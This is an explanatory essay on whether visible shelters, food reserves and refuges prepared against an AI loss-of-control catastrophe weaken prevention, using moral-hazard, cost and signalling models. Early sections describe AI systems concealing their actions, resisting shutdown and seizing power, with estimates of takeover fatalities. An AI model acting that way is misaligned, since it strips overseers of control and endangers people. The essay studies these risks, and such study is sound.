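# Whether visible preparation for an AI catastrophe weakens efforts to prevent one

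## Preparing to recover from an AI catastrophe, and two worries about it

Most work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns prevention, which means lowering the chance of a catastrophe through measures such as testing models or regulating the companies that build them. A smaller body of work concerns preparedness, which means reducing the harm if a catastrophe happens anyway, through measures such as shelters, food reserves, archives of essential knowledge and plans for restarting power grids. People disagree about how visible preparations affect prevention. Some critics fear that a plan for surviving a catastrophe makes those in charge less anxious to avoid one. Others fear that onlookers will take the plan as a sign that the experts expect prevention to fail.

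### Losing control, and who might survive it

The catastrophe here is loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some find them implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

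*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins its scheme for handling these events by separating those where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". A recovery plan is useful only in the first case, where people can still contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. In the second, the useful work has to be done beforehand, by closing off the routes by which a system could permanently escape control.

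People might survive and still never regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost for good any say over where civilisation goes. They write the total probability of ending in at least one of them as

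P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once C has happened. Prevention lowers P(C), and preparedness raises Q. The last term covers cases such as a slow slide into permanent disempowerment with no disaster along the way, and a food store does nothing about those.

How large Q could be depends on how the damage comes about. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argued in Scientific American that some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and dispersed, and the warheads too few to irradiate all usable farmland. A participant in the online forum thread *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* objected to this kind of argument that the AI would probably still be there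 after such a war and would probably kill the survivors. Another participant thought that a system trying to save effort might not bother with a few people living without technology far from cities, though it would find bunkers.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, which by default would destroy the conditions people need to live. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually command, so goals that gave human survival even slight weight could be enough. Greenblatt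 calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of even that slight weight at no more than 10 to 15%. Any survivors would still live under AI systems that held effectively all power, and shelters would not change that.

The case for preparing is clearest when the harm comes from the response to the AI. To stop a system that has spread through data centres and networks, a government might have to shut down communications or electricity over a wide area, and Gruetzemacher expects the most severe shutdowns to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Almost everyone would still be alive when the power went off, and how many survived after that would depend heavily on the supplies the country had stored.

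### What people propose to build, and who would see it

A refuge is a stocked and isolated shelter meant to let a small group survive and rebuild. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) examined the idea in detail in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* and quoted several earlier advocates. One of them, Jason Matheny, repeated in 2007 an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that a refuge housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, and pointed out that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas. Hanson thought so small a group would have to start again from hunting and gathering, and suggested stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. Zhang (2022), in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, proposed other uses for refuges, such as developing medical countermeasures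 during a global biological disaster. That proposal is aimed at "non-agentic" threats, meaning dangers that do not pursue anyone, so it leaves out a hostile AI.

Stores of food reach more people. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, recommend placing them where people are likely to survive, such as rural highlands near the equator, because an asteroid impact, a very large eruption or a nuclear war could fill the air with dust and cripple farming. Gruetzemacher adds supply chains for medicines and spare capacity in the power system, since an emergency shutdown would interrupt supplies of both medicine and power.

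Some proposals aim to preserve knowledge. Maher and Baum propose catastrophe-proof libraries and schools to make up for the loss of social memory. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of how civilisations collapse and recover, contains a similar idea, "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. It cites the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples, as a working example of insurance for civilisation. One proposal is specific to AI. The forum post *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* suggests distributing "alignment backup kits", copies of the research on making AI systems do what people intend, and paying small grants to people around the world to store them securely.

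These measures differ greatly in how visible they are. Switzerland's shelters are highly public. By Beckstead's figures, the country had 300,000 communal bunkers, enough for its whole population of 7.6 million with a million places to spare, and a 1978 law required new homes to include a fallout shelter or their builders to pay a fee. The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a West Virginia resort hotel, and kept it secret until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Private shelters fall somewhere between. Harrison Dupré, in *Just in Case*, describes technology billionaires preparing for disaster, with fear of AI adding to their worries, and recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called a roughly 5,000-square-foot underground space in Hawaii a "little shelter".

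Backup power looks like ordinary maintenance, and an archive on a hard drive goes unnoticed unless its owner publicises it. National food and continuity plans are harder to judge from outside, because a plan the public cannot see may be secret or may not exist. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for the resilience of American society, but Gruetzemacher writes that the public cannot tell how well its plans would hold up if infrastructure failed nationwide, and he is sceptical that they would.

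### How much a refuge would add

Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much. He argued that a refuge would help only if a global catastrophe occurred, the people inside survived it, and they then had some advantage that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

The world already contains many accidental refuges, which weakens the case for the bet. Besides government bunkers there are private ones, including 1,100 shelters that one American company had built by 2010. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, with crews that typically number over 100 and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology, and their isolation protects them from diseases that spread elsewhere. These refuges have gaps, since submarine crews were overwhelmingly male, shelters rarely held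 more than about a year's food, and isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial society. Still, it is hard to describe a disaster that would kill all of these groups but spare the residents of a new refuge. Beckstead found two candidates, a pandemic designed to kill everyone and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt, and thought both doubtful.

He classed runaway AI as "overkill", alongside alien invasion, because a powerful hostile force would have little trouble killing any survivors. He saw more of a role for refuges in a food crisis or a social collapse. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's total food or skills, but its residents might be the only group with supplies, skills and organisation in one place. Even so, he guessed that money would do more good if spent on biosecurity, nuclear security, general stocks of what survivors need, or testing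 ways to expand food production quickly.

His verdict on AI needs a qualification, because people could lose control of AI without a system hunting down survivors. If the harm came from an engineered pandemic, a war or a months-long blackout, the result would look more like his food crisis or social collapse, and broad stores of food and medicine would help far more people than a bunker for a hundred. So bunkers, the most conspicuous kind of preparation, may also be among the least useful against AI, and a politician or executive who felt reassured by them would be making a mistake.

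### Complacency and the signal

The complacency worry rests on that possible mistake. People work to avoid a loss roughly in proportion to how bad they expect it to be. If a government believes that its stores and recovery plans would carry the country through, losing control of an AI system looks less terrible, and the delay and expense of prevention look harder to justify. A simple formal model can make this trade-off exact. The belief has this effect whether or not it is true, and the worry is greater when decision-makers have a place in the shelter and the public does not.

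The signal worry is about the odds of disaster rather than its severity. A signal is an action from which observers infer what the actor knows or believes. AI researchers and officials presumably know more about the danger than most voters do, so when they spend money on surviving a catastrophe, voters may conclude that these experts doubt that prevention will work.

These effects can push in opposite directions, because visible preparation can cause complacency by making failure look survivable while also signalling that failure is likely. A voter who had never taken loss of control seriously might hear that the government was storing food against it and begin to demand strict rules for AI companies. This would be crowding in, where preparedness increases prevention. The same voter might instead fall into fatalism, the belief that effort will not change the outcome, and stop paying attention.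 Anyone who objects to visible shelters because of the signal therefore has to show that fatalism is a more common response than demands for prevention.

In theory, greater danger can weaken prevention efforts even if people do not despair. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk of extinction makes people give less weight to the future, so long-term investments become less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction. Having children does not change this, because extinction would kill their descendants too. People in the model may still believe that prevention works, but they value its distant benefits less. The model cannot show whether frightened people behave this way.

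Secrecy can block one of the two effects without blocking the other. While the Greenbrier bunker was secret, voters could infer nothing from it, but an official who knew about it could still feel safer.

AI developers choose how long to test a model and whether to release it, usually with competitors close behind, and a recovery plan that others pay for gives them an argument for going ahead. Governments write the rules and, in an emergency, would have to order the shutdowns. Gruetzemacher expects preparedness to make governments more willing to act, since a leader who knows that the country can feed itself through a blackout has less reason to hesitate. Voters put pressure on both developers and governments.

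A simpler worry is that funders have limited budgets. Sienicki and Sienicki regard prevention and recovery as complementary but note that both may need the same resources, so money can move from one to the other without anyone's beliefs changing. One researcher surveyed for Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* took a stronger position, saying that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true of extinction, but it is a much weaker argument against preparing for blackouts and shortages that nearly everyone would at first survive.

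### Moral hazard and crowding out

People often call the complacency worry "moral hazard", a term from insurance. Nineteenth-century fire insurers distinguished a building's physical hazards, such as timber walls, from the moral hazard posed by its owner. An owner whose insurer would pay for a fire had less reason to prevent one, and a dishonest owner had a reason to start one. Economists later dropped the suggestion of bad character and used the term to mean taking less care against a loss because someone else would bear part of it. This is why insurers leave the customer to pay the first part of any claim.

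A country that stores food for its own people has no insurer. It pays for the stores and suffers any remaining loss itself, even if it then spends less on prevention. The climate economist Gernot Wagner raised this objection to the term "moral hazard" in the debate over solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief that draws on an article he wrote with Christine Merk, he calls the term a misnomer and prefers to speak of geoengineering "crowding out" cuts in emissions. He considers that effect clearly real and expects vested interests to exploit it, but he doesn't accept it as a reason to stop research.

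"Crowding out" is also the better term for AI shelters. It covers any fall in prevention that preparedness causes, whether or not anyone has insurance, including when funders divide their budgets or officials feel falsely reassured. Moral hazard in the strict sense applies to a narrower case, in which an AI company keeps the profits from a risky release and counts on the state to pay for the recovery.

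No published study appears to have measured whether shelters or recovery plans for an AI catastrophe strengthen or weaken efforts to prevent one. There is little to measure so far. Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. A few executives have bunkers, but these are weak evidence because their owners have many other reasons for their decisions about AI. Better evidence has to come from fields where people have argued over the same question for longer: fallout shelters, emergency food for a nuclear winter, solar geoengineering, climate adaptation and flood defences.

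## When protection replaces prevention: a worked model

The complacency worry is a claim about how people make trade-offs, so a small model can show how big the effect might be and when it would do harm. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give the example of a homeowner, who can install a burglar alarm to make a break-in less likely or buy a safe to limit what a burglar can take.

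Testing an AI model before release is self-protection, like the alarm, and a national food reserve is self-insurance, like the safe. Insurance economists often call both "prevention", as *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) does. In arguments about catastrophes, the word usually covers only self-protection, and self-insurance is called preparedness. Some measures are hard to classify. Shutting down a system that has already begun to do damage counts as prevention or preparedness depending on when one thinks the catastrophe began.

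Someone with theft insurance has less use for a safe, so market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. But insurance can complement alarms, a result that Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls surprising. The blog Healthcare Economist works through the algebra. If the insurer can see the customer's precautions and prices the policy fairly, each precaution lowers the premium, so the customer saves money by being careful. If the insurer cannot see them, the customer gains little by being careful, which leads to moral hazard. A country is its own insurer, so it gets no premium discount for regulating AI well.

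### How much prevention is worth buying

Suppose a government must decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Call the spending x, the chance of a catastrophe p(x) and the loss if one happens L, with x and L in the same units of money. The loss includes deaths, which governments routinely value in money. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million for each death a policy is expected to avert.

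The government wants the smallest total of spending and expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its chance:

x + p(x)L

Suppose also that each unit of spending removes the same fraction, k, of whatever danger remains. Then

p(x) = p0·e^(−kx)

where p0 is the chance of catastrophe with no prevention at all. Early spending removes a lot of danger and later spending removes less, because less is left.

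One more unit of prevention costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by k·p0·e^(−kx)·L. The government should keep spending until the two are equal:

k·p0·e^(−kx)·L = 1

Solving for x gives the best level of spending, and putting that back into p(x) gives the chance of catastrophe that remains:

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L)

p = 1/(kL)

If k·p0·L is below 1, even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the best choice is to spend nothing.

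Suppose p0 = 0.2, k = 0.05 and L = 1000, which are invented numbers chosen to be easy to follow. Without prevention the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each unit spent removes about 5% of the remaining danger. The best spending is 20 × ln 10, or about 46, which brings the chance down to 2%. The expected loss is then 20 and the total cost about 66. The government stops there because another unit would cost 1 and reduce the expected loss by about 1, which is 5% of 20.

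### When spending less makes sense

Suppose the country already has a shelter that halves the loss, so that L falls to 500. The best spending on prevention drops to 20 × ln 5, or about 32, and the chance of catastrophe doubles to 4%. The expected loss stays at 20 because the catastrophe is twice as likely but half as bad.

This can be a sensible saving. If the government had kept spending 46 on prevention, its expected loss would have fallen to 10, for a total cost of 56. Cutting prevention adds 10 to the expected loss but saves almost 14 in spending, for a total of about 52. If the 500 covers all the remaining harm, including the deaths, the government has moved money from a place where it had become less useful.

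The expected loss stays at exactly 20 only because of the curve chosen for p(x). If the danger fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + ax) for some constant a, halving the loss would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 41% and the expected loss would go down. The size of the effect depends on the curve, but on any curve where spending lowers the danger, a smaller loss never justifies more prevention.

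The calculation also applies only if someone weighs both kinds of spending together, but Ihori and McGuire write in *National Adversity* (2008) that most governments treat them as totally separate. They imagine an island where every flood does the same damage. Without dikes, it floods every other year. With 6-foot dikes it floods every sixth year, and with 15-foot dikes every eleventh. The islanders can also store food for the flood year. Without dikes, they must set aside the whole store in a single dry year. With 6-foot dikes they can spread it over five dry years, and with 15-foot dikes over ten, so the dikes make the store cheaper.

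An agency in charge of dikes may overlook that saving. If the stores fully make up for a flood, the agency sees no benefit from dikes and builds none. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" because the problem comes from poor coordination, not from anyone passing costs to others. Their result is extreme because it assumes perfect stores, and no stock of food would make up for losing control of AI. A milder version could still arise in a country where one ministry regulates AI, another stores food, and neither considers how the other's work affects its own.

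### Whom the shelter covers

Cutting prevention does harm when the person who decides how much to spend on it is better protected than everyone else. Suppose the decision-maker and the public would each lose 1000 in a catastrophe, and the decision-maker considers only their own loss. Without a shelter, the decision-maker spends 46 on prevention, which is also what the public would choose. A private shelter that halves the decision-maker's loss reduces that spending to 32. The decision-maker's expected loss from a catastrophe is still 20, but the public now faces a 4% chance of losing 1000, an expected loss of 40.

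| Cut in the decision-maker's loss | Spending on prevention | Chance of catastrophe | Decision-maker's expected loss | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 2.00% | 20 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 2.02% | 20 | 20.2 |
| 10% | 43.9 | 2.22% | 20 | 22.2 |
| 25% | 40.3 | 2.67% | 20 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 32.2 | 4.00% | 20 | 40.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 20.00% | 20 | 200.0 |

The harm grows slowly at first and then very fast. With 90% protection the decision-maker spends nothing on prevention at all.

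That bottom row also describes an AI company with no bunker, if other people would bear nine-tenths of the damage from its mistakes. The company has only 100 at stake, so it spends nothing on prevention, and giving its executives a bunker cannot reduce that spending. A bunker does the most harm when the person who has it would otherwise have a lot to lose. When a company already has little to lose, that is the bigger problem, and banning bunkers would not fix it.

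Economists have reached similar conclusions with fuller models. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) find that when one party's precautions also protect others and the parties cannot coordinate, each invests too little. They suggest insurance with deductibles, or insurance that makes the party at fault pay, as partial remedies. Lohse and colleagues study protection that a whole community shares, such as police patrols. They find that private insurance reduces how much of it people provide, but that free riding always reduces it more. Their model treats each person's loss as independent, as burglaries roughly are, so it applies only loosely to a disaster that strikes everyone at once.

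The people taking the risk have at least talked about a shelter for themselves. Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence. Entry would be optional. He said the technology's makers would need protection because governments around the world would want it so badly, so the bunker would have been at least partly a defence against other people. His remark is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI took less care.

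There is laboratory evidence that private protection can weaken shared protection. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) gave groups of four a problem like the one villagers face when the sea is rising and they can build one dam around the village or separate dams around their own houses. Each member had 90 units on average. The shared solution cost 180 units and protected all four members, while a private one protected only its buyer. Anyone left unprotected lost their remaining units.

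When no private solution was available, 78% of groups paid for the shared one. The experimenters then offered private solutions at prices from 75 down to 45, and cooperation fell as the price fell. At a price of 45, none of the groups whose members had equal resources built the shared solution, and 93% of their members protected themselves privately. Among groups in which two members had 120 units and two had 60, 26% still built the shared solution, and 55% of members protected themselves privately.

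Four private solutions at 45 cost as much as one shared solution, so the equal groups wasted nothing by splitting up. The danger was clearer in the unequal groups, where richer members often contributed nothing and poorer members, who put most of their resources into cooperating, ran the highest risk of losing everything. Richer members who showed more concern for other people's welfare in a separate test gave more. Both dams in the villagers' story keep the water out, so the game models who gets protected, not the choice between prevention and preparedness. The warning applies to bunkers for a few people, since a food reserve that covers a whole population, including officials, does not create the same gap in protection.

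### Overrating the shelter

A government can also err by overestimating how well a shelter meant for everyone works. Suppose officials think it halves the loss when it actually does nothing. They spend 32 on prevention, accept a 4% chance of catastrophe, and face a true expected loss of 40. The total cost is about 72, compared with 66 if the shelter had never existed.

The country can come out ahead even if the shelter works less well than the officials think. Excluding the cost of building it, the total stays below 66 as long as the shelter cuts the loss by at least 15%, because the government has saved money on prevention. For someone who cares only about the harm, the shelter must cut the loss by the full 50%, or the expected loss ends up higher than it was without one. Bunkers would probably fail that test against a hostile AI, if Beckstead was right that such a system would have little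 trouble killing any survivors.

### What a refuge does for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley write that in a serious catastrophe refuges would save at most a small portion of the people now alive. This considerably weakens the worry about complacency, because a refuge offers very little insurance to a leader who cares about living citizens. If the refuge cuts the loss by 1%, spending on prevention falls from 46.1 to 45.9 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to 2.02%. A leader with a reserved place inside is an exception and belongs further down the table.

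Prevention, by contrast, mostly benefits people alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They estimate the gain at $646 billion, using a low value for each life and discounting future benefits heavily. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

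Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Even if a vast preparedness programme halved the number of Americans who would die, the benefits would still be more than two and a half times the cost. So a government that had done this calculation would have no reason to drop the measures because it owned shelters. They attribute the low spending to other causes. People find it hard to grasp how likely and how large a global catastrophe is, and anyone who works to prevent one pays much of the cost and receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to work on prevention.

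The model has different implications for longtermists, people who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future should go well. For many of them, the greatest loss in a catastrophe would be the future generations who never lived, and a refuge protects against that loss. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such protection, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges. But because a working refuge would greatly reduce the loss that longtermists care about most, the model gives a committed longtermist more reason than an ordinary politician to relax about prevention once the refuge exists. This is a problem because longtermists are also the people most likely to pay for a refuge.

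### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences more finely. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. For extinction to follow, a danger must get through all three layers, so the chances of getting through each one multiply:

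p = c·g·e

p is the chance of extinction, c the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving c, g or e halves p, whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that anyone with more money to spend should ask which of the three would be cheapest to halve. They expect each to become harder to reduce as spending on it grows, so a large budget should be split among all three, while a small one may be best spent on one.

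Shulman and Thornley use the same multiplication to show how defences make each other less valuable. They suppose, for illustration, a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in an existential catastrophe, which would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Together these give a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut that risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the chance of an outbreak ending in catastrophe, the same research would cut the risk by only a quarter of a point.

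Whether this is a reason to cut prevention depends on what else the money could do. A finance ministry choosing between AI regulation and hospitals has some reason to move money to hospitals once a shelter is in place, because regulation now averts less harm. A foundation that spends only on lowering the risk of extinction from AI has no such reason. If somebody else pays for the shelter, halving c still halves p, so prevention is as good a buy as before relative to the other layers. Longtermist donors whose money can go nowhere else therefore have no reason to cut prevention, but those who also fund work on pandemics or global poverty have some reason to, as the ministry does.

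The resilience layer may be very hard to improve against a hostile AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a danger in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody, and they include machine intelligence among their examples. Such an actor can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. When the chance of a threat getting through a layer is close to 100%, halving it may be prohibitively difficult, and the money should go elsewhere. However, they suggest that isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed underground refuges might help.

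Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not considered how the layers affect one another. Their formula allows e to fall without changing c, but critics of visible preparation fear that lowering e will raise c.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the government can always find the money for both prevention and a shelter. Suppose instead that it has a fixed 46 to spend and spends 10 of it on a shelter. Prevention falls to 36 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 3.3%. To keep the expected loss at 20, the shelter has to cut the loss from a catastrophe by about 39%, the same proportion by which spending the 10 on prevention would have cut the risk. A shelter that cut the loss by only 1% would leave the expected loss at almost 33. So a shelter that hardly tempts anyone to relax can still raise the expected loss if its funding comes from prevention.

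The model assumes that attention is unlimited and that the decision-maker already knows p0 and L. Real officials may never have thought about either. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the share of people who judged human extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. If a prompt can do that, a public argument about shelters might make the loss seem larger even though the shelters would reduce it. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to spending money, and officials busy with shelters have less time to regulate AI companies.

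The model also has only one decision-maker, while AI developers compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes earlier work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The companies can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but they don't race if it is high. If a shelter made disaster less harmful to both companies, it might have the same effect as a lower risk and move them from caution to racing, a much bigger change than the smooth decline in the table. People who are losing a race may not weigh the danger this way at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended mainly on the level of risk, their taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind drove the unsafe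 choices, and a shelter doesn't change a company's position in the race.

A precaution can leave the average outcome unchanged but make the worst outcome worse. Imagine a household with savings of 100 and an even chance of losing 50. It can pay 10 to cut that chance to 30%. Its average outcome is 75 either way, but if the loss happens despite the precaution, the household is left with 40 instead of 50, so a very cautious household might refuse to pay. Lohse and colleagues show that greater risk aversion always raises the best level of self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but can raise or lower the best level of self-protection, which reduces its probability. A more risk-averse government might therefore build more shelters without doing more to prevent the catastrophe.

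A shelter does nothing to reduce the loss from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Suppose such catastrophes account for half of L. A shelter that halves the remaining loss then cuts the total by only a quarter, and the best spending on prevention is 40. Officials who forgot about these cases would spend 32 and face an expected loss of 30 instead of 20.

Finally, the model holds p0 and k fixed, but preparedness could change both. Reserves that made an emergency shutdown easier to sustain might make prevention more effective, raising k. The best level of spending on prevention depends on p0 and L only through their product, so if a shelter halved the loss but also convinced a government that a catastrophe was twice as likely as it had thought, spending would stay at 46.

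## What a shelter tells the people who see it

A shelter can change how likely people think a catastrophe is, as well as how much they would lose in one. When AI researchers or officials build a shelter, how much voters should infer about the risk depends on how likely the builders were to build it even if they thought the risk was low.

### Updating on a shelter

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a voter considers two possibilities. The experts may expect prevention to fail, to which the voter gives 10%, or they may expect it to work and simply be prudent people, which gets the other 90%. Suppose also that experts who expected failure would build a shelter with probability 0.6, and prudent ones with probability 0.3. After seeing a shelter, the voter should believe that the experts expect failure with probability

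(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, the experts expect failure in 10, and 6 of those countries have shelters. In the other 90, the experts are merely prudent, and 27 of those countries have shelters. So the experts expect failure in only 6 of the 33 countries with shelters.

If prudent experts would build with probability 0.55, the 10% rises only to about 11%. If they would build with probability 0.05, it rises to 57%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the pessimists' and the prudent experts' probabilities of building, so a shelter that both groups are almost equally likely to build does little to help anyone tell them apart. Swiss law requires shelters in new homes, so people learn little from one more shelter in Bern about what Swiss officials think of nuclear war. They would learn much more about officials'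 views on AI from the first national food reserve set up specifically against loss of control over AI.

Voters can also learn from a missing shelter. With the first set of numbers, a voter who sees that the experts have built nothing should lower their estimate from 10% to about 6%. The average is still 10%, because the estimate had a one-in-three chance of rising to 18% and a two-in-three chance of falling to 6%. So anyone who opposes visible shelters because they alarm people has to accept that their absence reassures people, and this reassurance is false if the experts hold back only to avoid causing alarm.

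Voters can only interpret a shelter using their own guess about how often prudent people build them, and that guess may be wrong. A government can correct it by pointing to other countries' reserves, or by storing food for blackouts and volcanic eruptions as well as for an AI catastrophe.

### Cost, secrecy and other spending

An expensive shelter is usually stronger evidence than a cheap one that its owner thinks a catastrophe is likely. A shelter that halves a loss of 1000 lowers the expected loss by 10 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and by 100 for someone who puts it at 20%. If the shelter costs 50, only the second person has a good reason to buy it. Cheap precautions make sense even for people who think the danger is remote, so observers learn little from them. The buyer's wealth also matters, because a bunker costing millions may be a minor purchase for a technology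 executive, and is then weaker evidence than the same purchase by someone less wealthy.

A secret shelter sends no signal until someone exposes it, but then the secrecy can make the signal stronger, since voters may conclude that officials hid the shelter because they knew something alarming. The reason for secrecy can also be innocent. A bunker for Congress, for example, would protect people poorly if an enemy knew where to aim. A secret food reserve for the whole population would be harder to explain, because it would not need hiding in the same way.

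Spending more on prevention alongside a shelter can reverse the signal. Suppose prudent experts would push for more prevention with probability 0.6, while experts who expect failure would do so with probability only 0.2, because they think the money would be wasted. If each group decides about prevention and shelters separately, a voter who sees both a new shelter and more prevention should lower the probability that the experts expect failure from 10% to about 7%, but should raise it to 31% after seeing the shelter without the extra prevention.

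| What the voter sees | Probability if the experts expect failure | Probability if they are merely prudent | Voter's belief that they expect failure (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine shelter | 0.60 | 0.55 | 11% |
| A less common shelter | 0.60 | 0.30 | 18% |
| A very unusual shelter | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% |
| A secret shelter, after exposure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 40% |
| A less common shelter and more prevention | 0.12 | 0.18 | 7% |
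| A less common shelter and no more prevention | 0.48 | 0.12 | 31% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI shelters. The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages. A government worried about what its shelters signal would do better to visibly expand prevention at the same time than to hide the shelters.

### A likely catastrophe or an unstoppable one

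Voters who see a shelter may conclude that the experts expect failure. That gives them a reason to demand more prevention if they think the experts consider a catastrophe likely because politicians have done too little, but a reason to give up if they think the experts believe nothing anyone does will stop it.

In the earlier cost model, the first conclusion raises p0, the danger before any prevention, and the second lowers k, the effectiveness of each unit spent. The best spending was about 46 in the main example, where p0 was 0.2 and k was 0.05. If a new shelter convinces the government that p0 is really 0.4, the best spending rises to about 60. If it convinces the government that k is only 0.005, so that each unit removes half a percent of the danger, the best spending falls to zero.

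Between these cases, the best level of spending in the model can rise as prevention becomes less effective. If k falls from 0.05 to 0.02, it rises from 46 to about 69, because weaker prevention takes more spending to do the job. Someone who calculates carefully should therefore respond to moderate pessimism about prevention by trying harder, and should give up only when prevention is nearly useless. Frightened people may give up much sooner, and psychologists have studied when they do.

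### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to change what people do, like a warning on a cigarette packet. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some of these messages fail. According to the model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

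People who perceive a threat and think they can do something useful about it act to control the danger. The rest control their fear instead by distancing themselves emotionally from the risk or denying it, as ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* explains. A diagram in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a later chapter on the model, shows these responses as separate branches, with another for people who perceive no threat and so do not respond.

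A shelter fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is evidence of a threat but offers survival rather than prevention as the remedy. A frightened voter could control the danger by demanding a place inside, and never ask for tighter rules on AI companies. If Witte is right, builders who want their shelter to strengthen prevention should also point people towards a preventive measure that the public will believe can work.

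The evidence on fear appeals, gloomy climate messages and AI warnings all comes from people reading, hearing or writing about a danger. None of it measures how people react to a physical shelter, which could affect them more or less than a message does. A shelter costs more than an alarming article, so it may be more convincing evidence of what its builder believes. But unlike an article, it can't explain what people should do.

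*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. Messages that assured people that the remedy worked, or that they could carry it out, had larger effects.

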